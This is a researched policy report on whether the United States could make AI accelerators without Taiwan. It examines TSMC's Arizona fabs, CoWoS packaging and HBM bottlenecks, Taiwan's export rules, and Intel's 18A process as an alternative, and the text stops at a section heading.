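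Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in the United States have fallen since 2022. That year Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said that it cost about 50% more than in Taiwan. In 2025 Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, put the extra cost of processing a wafer in Arizona at less than 10%. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the same year that AMD paid between 5% and 20% more for chips from Arizona. Both 2025 figures could be right, because Hutcheson was estimating TSMC's costs and Su was describing what a customer pays.

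The premium is small because most of a fab's cost is machines, which cost about the same everywhere. But TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in January 2023 that buildings and facilities could cost four to five times as much in the United States. TSMC can afford the extra cost. Its gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, and it expects its overseas fabs to lower that margin by two to three percentage points in the early years and three to four later.

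The Arizona business's profit fell from NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million (a little over $1 million) in the third, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). Culpium later reported that a power failure at an outside supplier had cut off industrial gases in September, stopping the fab and forcing TSMC to scrap thousands of wafers. The campus had only one working fab, so no other fab there could make up the lost output. By July 2026 the fab was contributing to TSMC's profits again, according to Chen.

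None of these costs would deter a government that wanted chips quickly. A 20% premium on a $20,000 wafer is $4,000, and a wafer yields enough dies for about 20 Blackwell GPUs, so the government would pay about $200 more for each GPU, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

### What Phoenix still needs from Taiwan

TSMC started the Phoenix fab with people trained in Taiwan. In August 2024 the *New York Times* reported that about half of the 2,200 employees there had come from Taiwan. The share has probably fallen as TSMC has hired locally, but for each new process TSMC needs engineers who have already run it, and most of them work in Taiwan.

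Research is even more concentrated in Taiwan, where TSMC develops its processes before transferring them to other sites. The research center planned for Arizona could eventually take on some of this work. A fab can keep making the same chip without new research, so in a breakout lasting a year, losing engineering support would matter more than losing research.

The Phoenix plant gets its materials from suppliers in several countries. Wei said in January 2025 that chemicals cost about five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, and that TSMC had found it worthwhile to ship sulfuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and truck it to Arizona. American suppliers could replace some of these imports at a higher price, but they would need time to build plants that can make sufficiently pure materials. The Stimson Center notes that Taiwan has more than 300 companies covering design, fabrication,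 packaging and testing. Because these companies are close together, problems are easier to solve and the industry is hard to copy elsewhere.

The machines are the main exception. In its announcement of its 2022 ceremony in Phoenix, TSMC named Applied Materials, ASM, ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron as tool suppliers. They are American, Dutch and Japanese companies, so the United States and its allies already control the supply of the most expensive equipment.

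Taiwan also restricts which processes its companies can take abroad. In April 2025 its legislature strengthened the government's power to refuse large overseas investments on security grounds. Officials at first described an "N-1" rule, under which an overseas fab must stay at least one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan. In late 2025 they described an "N-2" rule, which requires a gap of at least two generations.

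How strict the N-2 rule is depends on what counts as a generation. When the second Arizona fab starts making N3 chips in 2027, Taiwan should be making both N2 and A16. If A16 counts as a separate generation, N3 will be two generations behind and the fab will comply. But A16 belongs to the N2 family, and TSMC describes A14 as the next full step after N2. If A16 doesn't count separately, N3 will be only one generation behind until A14 enters production in 2028, and the third Arizona fab, which will make N2, will be only one generation behind after that. TSMC therefore seems to expect either that A16 will count as a generation or that its Arizona fabs will get an exemption.

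The rule will matter more for accelerators toward 2030 than it does now. The leading accelerators of 2026 use processes that Phoenix already runs or will run in 2027. If designers move to A14 around the end of the decade and Taiwan enforces a gap of two generations, American fabs could make only older, less efficient designs.

### The January 2026 trade agreement

In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan reached a trade agreement meant to move more chipmaking to America. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American semiconductor and AI-related industries. Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion, which the Stimson Center describes as credit for those companies. That description fits the terms published in January, which provide for credit guarantees, better than the Commerce Department's description in July of the second sum as "additional Taiwan investment".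 Adding the two sums to get $500 billion of investment would be a mistake, because the credit may finance some of the same projects.

The Commerce Department credits the agreement for TSMC's July increase. Wei gave more weight to demand from American customers, but also thanked federal, state and city governments for their support. The agreement and customer demand probably both contributed, because TSMC had orders to fill and a reason to avoid tariffs.

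The United States imposes tariffs on some chips under Section 232, a law on imports that affect national security, and the agreement lets Taiwanese companies avoid them by building American fabs. While a fab is under construction, its owner can import up to 2.5 times its planned capacity tariff-free. Once the fab is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. If TSMC finished American fabs able to make 100,000 wafers a month, it could import another 150,000 a month tariff-free. The agreement encourages production in the United States but still lets more chips come tariff-free from Taiwan than the new American fabs can make.

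The Trump administration wants domestic fabs to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. Taiwan's government has called moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States impossible, but that is a different target. The American goal could include chips from Intel and Samsung and would not require Taiwan to close anything. Still, by January 2029 TSMC can contribute little more than the output of its first two Arizona fabs and perhaps the early output of a third. On its January 2026 earnings call, TSMC said that a significant share of its 2-nanometre capacity would eventually be in the United States but that Taiwan would remain its main base, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

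### From wafers to accelerators

A Blackwell GPU contains two logic dies, each close to the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. About 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer. If $W$ is the number of wafers a month, $s$ the share of them used for AI chips and $y$ the yield, the fab makes enough dies each year for

$$G = 12 \times W \times s \times \frac{60y}{2}$$

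Neither Nvidia nor TSMC publishes the yield for dies this large. At an assumed yield of 70%, a wafer gives 42 good dies, enough for 21 GPUs.

The plant's capacity is also uncertain. TSMC says on its website only that the campus will make "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. The best figure for the first fab is the 20,000 a month in the 2020 plan, though actual output may differ. In December 2022 TSMC said the first two fabs would together make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or 50,000 a month. In the longer term it plans a "Gigafab cluster", which means at least 100,000 wafers a month, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*.

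| Stage | Wafers a month | All AI chips | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fab, 2026 (2020 plan) | 20,000 | 5.0 million GPUs a year | 2.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Two fabs, 2028 (plan) | 50,000 | 12.6 million | 6.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Gigafab cluster, 2030 (plan) | 100,000 | 25.2 million | 12.6 million | 2.5 million |

The timing in both later rows is optimistic. If the second fab takes the usual one to two years to reach full production, the two fabs may not make 50,000 wafers a month until late 2028 or 2029. TSMC has not set a date for the Gigafab cluster. If the fourth fab is built at the same pace as the third, it would start volume production around the middle of 2029, and the campus could reach 100,000 wafers a month in about 2030 at the earliest.

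The estimate for the first fab also depends on yield, the share of dies that work. The fab could supply at most 3.6 million GPUs a year if half the dies work, and at most 6.5 million if 90% do. For the later fabs, the number of GPUs is a rougher guide to computing power, because those fabs will make newer chips. The GPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin also has two reticle-sized dies, so a wafer produces a similar number of GPUs, but each one does more computing.

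Even so, this one fab could add a surprising amount of AI compute. A Blackwell counts as about 2.3 H100 equivalents (H100e), so five million would add 11.6 million H100e in a year. That is more than a third of the roughly 30 million H100e that Epoch AI's growth rates imply the whole world added in 2026. Yet 20,000 wafers a month is only about 1.4% of the wafers TSMC ships across all its nodes.

TSMC does not publish how much of the Phoenix fab makes AI chips. According to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026), TSMC names Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm as customers for its American-made chips. Apple buys chips mainly for phones and computers, and Qualcomm plans to make Snapdragon processors in Arizona. The AI share is probably between a tenth and a half, although nothing public rules out a higher one.

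A breakout government could try to raise that share by ordering other customers to give up their wafers. Switching production should be quicker in Phoenix than at many fabs because the plant already makes Blackwell wafers. If half the fab already makes AI chips and the rest switches to Blackwell on the first day, the switch would add dies for 2.5 million GPUs a year. An accelerator takes five to eight months to make, so only 0.8 million to 1.5 million extra GPUs could be ready within twelve months. They would add about 2 million to 3.4 million H100e, or 5% to 8% of the American stock at the end of 2026. If only a tenth of the fab makes AI chips today, the gain would be nearly twice as large. The second fab opens too late to add much in that first year, and the extra dies from the first would still need HBM and capacity on packaging lines, most of which are in Taiwan.

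## Arizona-made chips that are packaged in Taiwan

As of July 2026, TSMC sent every chip it made in the United States to Taiwan for packaging because all of its CoWoS lines were there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. TSMC's Phoenix fab could supply the logic dies for about five million GPUs a year, but the company cannot finish any of those GPUs without Taiwan.

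### From Phoenix to Taiwan and back

TSMC's Phoenix fab made its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025 and had reached volume production by summer 2026. In July 2026 it produced some of the first American-made dies for the GB300, a later Blackwell product. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported that these dies would also be flown to Taiwan.

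A wafer spends roughly three to five months in the Phoenix fab and then travels about 7,000 miles to Taiwan. There, TSMC cuts it into dies, joins the good ones to stacks of memory that mostly come from South Korea, and tests the finished GPUs. The GPUs then go to server makers. Foxconn is building a factory in Houston that will mount GPUs in server trays, and Wistron, another Taiwanese manufacturer, will assemble and test whole systems in Fort Worth. A die made in Phoenix can therefore cross the Pacific twice before it reaches a data center in Texas.

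In normal times, TSMC and its customers lose little by flying Arizona-made wafers to Taiwan for packaging. A month's output of 20,000 wafers contains less than three tonnes of silicon, and transit takes only a few days in a process that lasts five to eight months. The ease of shipping helps explain why American packaging has lagged behind American wafer production.

Public claims about domestic production can obscure the reliance on packaging in Taiwan. Nvidia says it plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. Tom's Hardware points out that most of this sum is the value of finished systems from plants such as those in Houston and Fort Worth, and the GPUs in those systems will arrive from Taiwan already packaged.

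### How CoWoS works

A Blackwell data center GPU combines two logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. TSMC assembles them using CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), a process named for the order of its steps.

TSMC starts with the interposer, the wiring layer beneath the dies and memory. It makes interposers on 12-inch wafers, as it does chips, and each wafer has room for roughly 15 packages of Blackwell's size. In the original CoWoS, the interposer is a single sheet of silicon. Blackwell uses a newer version, CoWoS-L, which sets small silicon bridges into a moulded layer, because a single sheet large enough for Blackwell is hard to make without defects.

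Machines then place logic dies that have passed testing on the interposer, where thousands of microscopic solder bumps connect each die to the wiring. They attach the HBM stacks beside the dies in the same way. An error of a few thousandths of a millimetre can spoil a connection. TSMC fills the gaps under the parts with resin, seals the parts in a moulding compound, thins the wafer and cuts it into separate units.

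Each unit next goes onto a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart for an ordinary server board. The substrates for these packages use an insulating film called ABF and are made mostly in Japan and Taiwan. The silicon, resin and substrate expand by different amounts when heated, so a large package can warp and crack its connections. TSMC adds a lid and runs the final tests with the chip hot and under load.

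One bad connection made during packaging can ruin two good logic dies and eight good memory stacks, because nobody can take the package apart and reuse them. To deliver $N$ working GPUs when a share $y$ of its packages work, a line needs $N/y$ sets of parts. In May, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* that TSMC's packaging yields had passed 98%. At a 98% yield, 100,000 working GPUs use about 102,000 sets of parts, and TSMC throws away some 16,000 memory stacks. A new plant with an 80% yield would need 125,000 sets and throw away 200,000 stacks. If HBM were as scarce as it was in 2026, those losses would reduce the number of accelerators that other plants could finish.

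Yield is one reason ordinary packaging plants cannot take over, and equipment is another. Most packaging plants attach a single chip to a substrate with wires or fairly large solder bumps, while a CoWoS line needs clean rooms, lithography and wafer-thinning tools, much like a fab. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) puts the delivery time for this equipment at seven to nine months or more. After the tools arrive, engineers have to raise the yield, and each chip designer has to test its product on the line before ordering in volume. A company that already had a suitable clean room would probably need more than a year to complete these steps.

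A few specialists can do some of the packaging sooner. Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that TSMC's outside packaging contractors were expanding. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) describes Nvidia and the large cloud companies seeking capacity from Amkor, an American contractor, and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. These efforts help with the shortage, but none of them adds a CoWoS line in the United States.

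### TSMC's capacity since 2023

TSMC does not publish its monthly CoWoS capacity, so the usual figures come from suppliers, analysts and the trade press. Its growth plan is better documented. The Chinese news article *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美* (赵, 2026) reports that TSMC planned to expand CoWoS by more than 80% a year on average between 2022 and 2027, a nineteenfold increase.

| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Where the figure comes from |
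|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 20,000 or fewer | Calculated backwards from the later figures, at 80% growth a year |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | Estimate in the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, relayed by AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Market talk reported by Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 | TSMC's plan according to TechNews, relayed by AsiaAI.FYI |

The 2023 figure is the least reliable, because growth was certainly uneven from year to year, but the estimates are consistent enough to suggest that capacity grew at least sixfold between 2023 and the end of 2026. The estimates count interposer wafers, which are not directly comparable with the logic wafers from Phoenix. If the lines made only Blackwell-sized packages, at 15 to a wafer, 130,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 23 million packages a year.

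Packaging has grown faster than wafer production because it is cheaper to expand. TSMC said on its July earnings call that 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, would go to packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items, and 70% to 80% to advanced processes. If the 2027 estimate is right, TSMC will add capacity for about 70,000 CoWoS wafers a month within roughly a year of December 2026, an increase of more than half. It could not expand N3 wafer production that quickly because most of its new N3 fabs open later.

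Almost all the new packaging lines are in Taiwan. TSMC has packaging plants in six parts of the island, and the largest new site is in the southern county of Chiayi. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes a town of about 40,000 people where one of the world's largest packaging bases is replacing sugarcane fields. Construction can be delayed even there. TrendForce (2025) reported that builders had found archaeological remains at the first plant's site, so the second plant moved ahead of it, with production due in 2026 at the second plant and 2027 at the first.

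Only part of TSMC's packaging site in Chiayi will serve AI. According to 赵, equipment makers expect the first plants to start with a different kind of packaging for Apple's chips and add CoWoS later. TSMC broke ground on a third plant there in June 2026.

### Whether packaging is still the bottleneck

CNAS says packaging was a binding limit on accelerator production in 2023. By May 2026 it was citing SemiAnalysis's description of TSMC's CoWoS packaging as "tight but easing". According to a June headline on the site that published 赵's article, the CoWoS shortfall would narrow from 20% to 10%.

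But CNAS also reports a case in which packaging was apparently still the limit. Industry analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 TPU production from four million to three million, reportedly because Google could not get enough CoWoS capacity. These were not Google's production targets, so the size of the shortfall depends on how accurate the original forecast was. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom later delivered roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, an annual rate of 3.2 million, which is consistent with the lower forecast.

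Packaging still seems to have been short in the second half of 2026. Wang reported that Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" on July 16. Wei was answering a question about competition from Intel's packaging, and had a reason to suggest that customers went to Intel only because TSMC was full. But in September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found CoWoS still in short supply, along with TSMC's two newest processes. In late October, Tom's Hardware published *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. TSMC has not confirmed that it plans to raise prices, and higher equipment costs could be part of the reason for an increase, but a supplier with idle lines would be unlikely to consider one.

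These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Packaging capacity grew very quickly, so the shortage eased but did not end, and it became less severe than the shortages of N3 wafers and HBM. Capacity was also unevenly shared. According to Chen's supply-chain sources, Nvidia and Apple held most of TSMC's advanced wafer and packaging capacity. Google could therefore run out of packaging while Nvidia was held back by something else.

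Packaging was therefore still a limit in December 2026 for a US government trying to increase accelerator production. More packaging capacity would have raised output only a little before memory or wafers ran out.

### Packaging projects in the United States

No company appears to have begun CoWoS production in the United States by December 2026. TSMC has started building a packaging plant and Amkor's is further along, but neither company has opened a packaging line there. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, and its EMIB method could replace CoWoS for some accelerators, though Nvidia does not list Intel among its manufacturing partners.

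| Project | Position in December 2026 | Production planned |
|---|---|---|
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona, first phase | Under construction since October 2025, building due in mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| Amkor, Peoria, second phase | Construction due to begin in late 2027 | After completion, due by the end of 2029 |
| TSMC's first packaging plant, Phoenix | Early construction | By 2029 |
| SK hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana (HBM) | Initial site work since April 2026 | Second half of 2028 |

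Amkor is the largest packaging and testing contractor headquartered in the United States. Apple and Nvidia are the lead customers for its campus in Peoria, a suburb of Phoenix. Evertiq's *Amkor expands Arizona campus to $12 billion investment* (2026) reported in September that customers had already committed to more than the first phase could handle. The first phase has 33,000 square metres of clean room. The second will add 60,000, nearly two-thirds of the total, but will not be ready until about the end of 2029.

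The second phase may also cost Amkor more than the first, because its construction is due to start nearly a year after the deadline for the 35% federal tax credit. Unless Congress extends the credit or the government treats both phases as one project, Amkor could lose it on the second phase, which is the larger part of the campus.

TSMC intends to use Amkor for packaging as well as its own plant. In October 2024, the two companies signed a memorandum of understanding under which TSMC would buy packaging and testing from Amkor in Peoria (TSMC 2024). Amkor (2026) announced a ten-year agreement 20 months later, in June 2026. The announcement gives no volumes, prices or start date, and it includes the standard legal warning that Amkor may finish the campus late or not at all.

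The agreement does not guarantee that Peoria will package accelerators. According to a news report reposted on SemiWiki, TSMC and Amkor will jointly choose the packaging technologies, and the options include CoWoS and InFO, a TSMC method used mainly for phone chips. Apple could fill much of the first phase with phone and laptop processors.

On July 23, 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand packaging and testing in Arizona, according to *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is about an eighth of the campus's planned cost. The article adds that packaging has at times limited Nvidia's accelerator shipments more than wafers have, so the payment would make commercial sense even if Nvidia had no worries about Taiwan.

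The timetable for TSMC's own packaging plant in Phoenix is less certain. In late 2025 TrendForce relayed a Taiwanese press report that TSMC could no longer wait for a new site and would repurpose one it already had. *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026) reported in April that the company planned to open the plant by 2029. It will offer both CoWoS and TSMC's methods for stacking logic dies. After the December groundbreaking, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) noted that TSMC had described only early construction work and had not named the packaging lines, the chips they would handle or a starting date.

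Taiwan's government has some control over this project too. In July 2026 its investment regulator approved a $20 billion transfer from TSMC to its Arizona subsidiary for a wafer fab and a packaging plant (Han, 2026, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*). The government has so far allowed packaging to move abroad, but TSMC may need its approval again for later plants.

Neither company has said how many CoWoS wafers these plants will process. By a rough calculation, if the first Phoenix fab made only Blackwell dies, it would supply enough for 420,000 GPUs a month, and packaging them would take about 28,000 CoWoS wafers. That is probably more than TSMC's entire monthly CoWoS capacity in 2023. If the first two fabs both reached their planned volume and made only AI chips, they would need about 70,000 CoWoS wafers a month, more than half of TSMC's worldwide capacity at the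 end of 2026. One new packaging plant could handle a useful share of Arizona's AI dies in 2028 or 2029, but it would have to expand greatly to handle all of them.

### Memory from South Korea, Japan and Taiwan

Packaging plants in Arizona would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Tom's Hardware reported in July 2026 that no American plant made or packaged it. Five million Blackwell GPUs would need 40 million HBM stacks, all of them from South Korea, Taiwan or Japan.

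SK hynix's $3.87 billion plant in Indiana will package HBM using memory dies made elsewhere, so it will change less than its location suggests. HBM production has two main stages. A memory fab makes the wafers, which takes months and requires very expensive clean rooms, and a packaging plant then stacks the memory dies and connects them. SK hynix will presumably send dies to Indiana from South Korea, much as TSMC now sends logic dies from Phoenix to Taiwan. If shipments stopped, a supply of unfinished dies in Indiana would help for a while, but the plant could not make more.

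Some of this memory also depends on Taiwan. CNAS notes that chipmakers use logic wafers for parts of memory chips. For HBM4, the generation after the one in Blackwell, TSMC makes SK hynix's base die, which sits at the bottom of each stack and controls it. If TSMC's fabs in Taiwan stopped, newer Korean memory could therefore run short too, unless SK hynix had a stockpile of base dies or another supplier.

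The memory makers also can't quickly produce much more. CNAS reports that they cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and that new memory fabs take years to build. Their progress in fitting more data into each square millimetre of silicon, which they relied on for decades, has slowed sharply over the past ten years. Each generation of accelerators also uses more HBM than the last. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said that the shortage could last until 2030. Nvidia has signed a multi-year supply deal with SK hynix, but the deal does more to secure Nvidia's own supply than to increase the total supply.

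South Korea poses a different political risk from Taiwan because it is an American ally and China does not claim it as territory. But if the United States left a compute cap that South Korea wanted to preserve, the South Korean government could withhold high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and new packaging plants in Arizona would not help. Micron's Japanese fabs might continue to supply some HBM, but Micron has only about 15% of the market across all its sites.

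### What Arizona's wafers are worth

The value of the Phoenix fab depends on whether its dies can reach a packaging line. Suppose half the fab makes Blackwell dies, enough for about 210,000 GPUs a month. While Taiwan is accessible, the dies can be packaged there, which takes about 14,000 CoWoS wafers a month, roughly a tenth of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026. Nvidia has presumably reserved that capacity already.

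If a breakout government switched the rest of the fab to Blackwell, it would need another 14,000 CoWoS wafers a month, only a fifth of the capacity TSMC may add during 2027. But customers have already placed orders into 2027, so TSMC would have to take the capacity from another customer. If that customer were Google or Amazon, the United States would gain Nvidia GPUs but lose other American accelerators.

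Without Taiwan's packaging lines, the smallest-supply rule gives a much lower output. The next table assumes that half the Phoenix fab makes Blackwell dies, no other American fab supplies any, and Intel's packaging is unavailable. The packaging capacities after 2026 are invented, because Amkor and TSMC have not published theirs. All figures are in GPUs per month.

| Situation without packaging in Taiwan | Dies enough for | HBM enough for | US packaging enough for | GPUs finished |
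|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 210,000 | 210,000 | 0 | **0** |
| First American lines open | 210,000 | 210,000 | 100,000 | **100,000** |
| American packaging catches up with the fab | 210,000 | 210,000 | 250,000 | **210,000** |
| The same, but with HBM only from Japan | 210,000 | 30,000 | 250,000 | **30,000** |

In the first case, Phoenix can keep making dies, but they go into storage. They would still have some value because the United States could finish them once a packaging line opened. In the second case, a line for 100,000 GPUs a month would need about 7,000 CoWoS wafers and would add roughly 2.8 million H100e in a year, compared with a total American stock of about 40 million H100e at the end of 2026. In the last case, the government has both a fab and enough packaging, and memory becomes the limit.

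A government that decided on a breakout in December 2026 could start the first American packaging line only slightly sooner. Packaging tools ordered immediately would arrive between July and September 2027, about when Amkor expects to finish its first building. Amkor would still have to install them, raise the yield and test Nvidia's designs. With priority for equipment and experienced engineers from Taiwan, the line might start in late 2027 instead of early 2028. Taking tools from working lines in Taiwan would be faster, but it would reduce output there for months before Arizona produced anything.

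## Intel's factories as a second source

Intel is the American company with the best chance of making accelerators without Taiwan. It has a leading-edge fab in Arizona and an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico. But Intel built its fabs to make its own processors, and the leading accelerator companies design their chips for TSMC's processes. In a breakout, Intel could probably package other companies' accelerators well before it could make their logic dies.

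### What Intel makes in the United States

Intel's most advanced process in volume production is 18A, which competes with TSMC's N3 and N2. Intel makes 18A chips mainly at Fab 52 in Chandler, Arizona. The fab became fully operational in the third quarter of 2025, according to TelecomTV's *Intel reports third-quarter 2025 financial results*.

Press reports put Fab 52's capacity at more than 10,000 wafer starts a week, or about 43,000 a month. That is twice the planned size of TSMC's first Phoenix fab, but the figure is presumably for a fully equipped fab, and Intel has been running fewer wafers. In July 2026, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) cited a report that 18A production was up to 15,000 wafers a month "at both sites", probably Arizona and Intel's development fab in Oregon. If 15,000 is the combined total, it equals about a third of Fab 52's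 reported capacity. If each site makes 15,000, the total is 30,000. Dave Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, said in the July edition of *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (Intel, 2026) that 18A output had grown more than 50% in one quarter.

Very little of this capacity serves other companies. Outside customers brought in $293 million of the foundry division's $5.8 billion revenue in the second quarter, or 5%, and Intel's own product divisions paid the rest. In the third quarter the division's revenue rose to $6.7 billion, but *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026) reported $6.3 billion of internal transactions, which leaves about $400 million from outside. Even that $400 million can include packaging and older processes.

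Intel also cannot make enough Xeon server processors to meet demand, and its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, calls increasing their supply the immediate priority. A breakout government could order Intel to set wafers aside for accelerators, but it would do better to take them from laptop chips than from Xeons. Servers full of accelerators need ordinary processors to run them, and Nvidia chose the Xeon 6 for its DGX Rubin NVL8 systems. PC sales, meanwhile, are in a slump that Intel expects to last at least through the first half of 2027, according to *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026).

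Intel's next manufacturing process is 14A. In October 2026 the company released version 0.9 of its design kit, the rules and models engineers need to design a chip for a process. Intel plans small-scale "risk" production of its own 14A products in the second half of 2027 and high-volume production in 2028. Blackwood notes that Intel named no new outside customer planning to use 14A in volume in its October results.

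In February 2025, Intel delayed the opening of the fab it is building in New Albany, Ohio, from 2026 to 2030. That July it said it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. Work was continuing in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the 2030 date holds, Intel will have to start production on its 14A process somewhere else, and the Ohio fab will not contribute to a rapid US expansion of AI compute that begins in the next three years.

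### The first outside customer and the 70% yield

On November 18, 2026, Tan told a conference in Austin that Intel had just signed the first customer for 18A. Pushkar Ranade, Intel's technology chief, then clarified that the customer would use 18A-P, an improved version of the process. Rojas (2026) reported in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* that Intel had not disclosed the customer's name, the volume or the expected revenue.

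This customer may not be the first. Socionext, a Japanese chip designer, said in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel has not explained how the new deal differs (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). Other reports have linked Apple to 18A-P for future Mac processors, though neither Apple nor Intel has confirmed a deal. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Foundry secures contract to build Microsoft's Maia 2 next-gen AI processor* covered an older report, also unconfirmed, that Intel would make an accelerator for Microsoft.

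The benefit to AI depends heavily on who the customer is. If Microsoft or another accelerator designer signed, Intel could be making frontier AI chips within a few years. If Apple signed, Intel would make laptop processors, which would help AI only indirectly, by reducing the number of wafers Apple needs from TSMC.

Large volumes are some way off. Intel began risk production of 18A-P in June and planned to introduce it in its own products by the end of 2026, according to 박 (2026) in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*. Full operation is due in 2027, according to 권 (2026) in *인텔 "1.8나노급 18A-P 공정, 외부 고객사 확보"*.

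Tan also said that 18A yields had reached 70%. He did not name a product, and the new customer will use the 18A-P process instead. 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026) adds that Tan did not say which dies Intel was counting. Intel could be counting all dies that pass basic electrical tests, only those that also reach their target speed and power use, or only those it can sell. People in the industry usually mean the first, which gives the highest number.

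Intel's main 18A products are Panther Lake, a laptop processor, and Clearwater Forest, a server processor. Panther Lake was the first to reach high volume, so the 70% probably refers mainly to its compute die. That die covers about 115 square millimetres, while each of Blackwell's two logic dies covers about 750, and defects are more likely to spoil a larger die. In the simplest model, defects fall at random. If a share $y$ of dies with area $a$ work, then on the same process the yield of dies with area $A$ is

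$$Y = y^{A/a}$$

If 70% of 115 mm² dies work, only about 10% of 750 mm² accelerator dies made on the same process would work. A wafer would then give six good accelerator dies, instead of the 42 it would give if 70% of them worked.

The real yield would probably be better, because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and accelerator designers include spare cores so they can switch off faulty ones. They can also divide a chip into smaller dies. Futurum Group's *Packaging the AI Frontier* (2026) argues that making a whole accelerator on a leading-edge process is wasteful because some of its parts work just as well on older processes. Still, a 70% yield on a laptop chip does not mean that Intel could match that yield on Blackwell-sized dies.

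The next table shows how many two-die accelerators Intel's 18A wafers could supply in a year if Intel made nothing else on them and had a suitable design.

| 18A wafers a month | At 10% yield | At 70% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 (lower reading of the July report) | 0.5 million | 3.8 million |
| 43,000 (Fab 52's reported capacity) | 1.6 million | 10.9 million |

At the top of that range, Fab 52 would be a serious alternative to TSMC's Arizona plant. But no leading accelerator has a version that Intel can make on 18A yet.

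### Why a design cannot simply move from TSMC to Intel

A chip's logical design describes what its circuits do, and much of it can move from one foundry to another. The physical layout fixes the positions of billions of transistors and the wires between them, and it works only on one manufacturing process or a closely related one. Each foundry has its own design rules, which set the permitted shapes, widths and spacings, and its own library of ready-made small circuits that engineers combine into larger ones.

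Moving a chip design from TSMC's N4 or N3 to Intel's 18A is an especially large change. 18A delivers power through the back of the wafer and uses a different type of transistor, while N4 and N3 carry both power and signals on the front. Engineers would have to place and wire the circuits again, then check that signals still arrive on time and that no part of the chip overheats.

An accelerator also needs specialised blocks, such as the circuits that connect it to HBM and other accelerators. Designers often license these from outside firms, which must adapt each block to the new process and prove it on a test chip. Intel says 18A-P is compatible with designs made for 18A, but that does not help a company whose design is for N3.

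Once the layout is finished, the first chips take months to make. If they have faults, engineers correct the design and wait months for another batch. The chips then go through qualification, in which the designer and its customers run them at high temperatures for long periods, test them in servers and adapt their software. A cloud company would normally wait until qualification is complete before ordering hundreds of thousands.

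Companies can have the same chip made at two foundries if they plan for it. In 2015 Samsung and TSMC each made a version of Apple's A9 phone processor, but Apple had prepared a physical design for each. Nvidia and Google would similarly have to prepare physical designs for Intel, probably with engineers they had meant to use on their next generation of chips.

TSMC's Wei says it takes two or three years to learn to use a new process fully, and that would apply to a move to Intel too. Wei heads Intel's main rival and has an interest in making the move sound hard, but Intel's own schedule is not much quicker. It leaves about 15 to 26 months between the October 2026 design kit for 14A and high-volume production in 2028, and that is for Intel's own designers, who had already worked with earlier versions of the kit.

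If Nvidia started an 18A-P design in December 2026, it would be ready between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029, by Wei's estimate. Making and packaging the accelerators takes another five to eight months, so the first deliveries would come between about May 2029 and August 2030. A government could shorten this by paying for several test chips at once and accepting a slower product. A frontier accelerator started now and made by Intel could therefore plausibly arrive as early as late 2028, though 2029 is more likely. Companies that had already begun, possibly including Intel's unnamed customer, could be ready sooner.

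Intel could also make more accelerators of its own. It is preparing a data center GPU called the D-Series, and in October it demonstrated that the chip would support one of Meta's AI models. But AI companies have spent years adapting their software to Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips, so switching would delay them even if Intel could supply enough D-Series GPUs.

### EMIB, and packaging TSMC's Arizona dies

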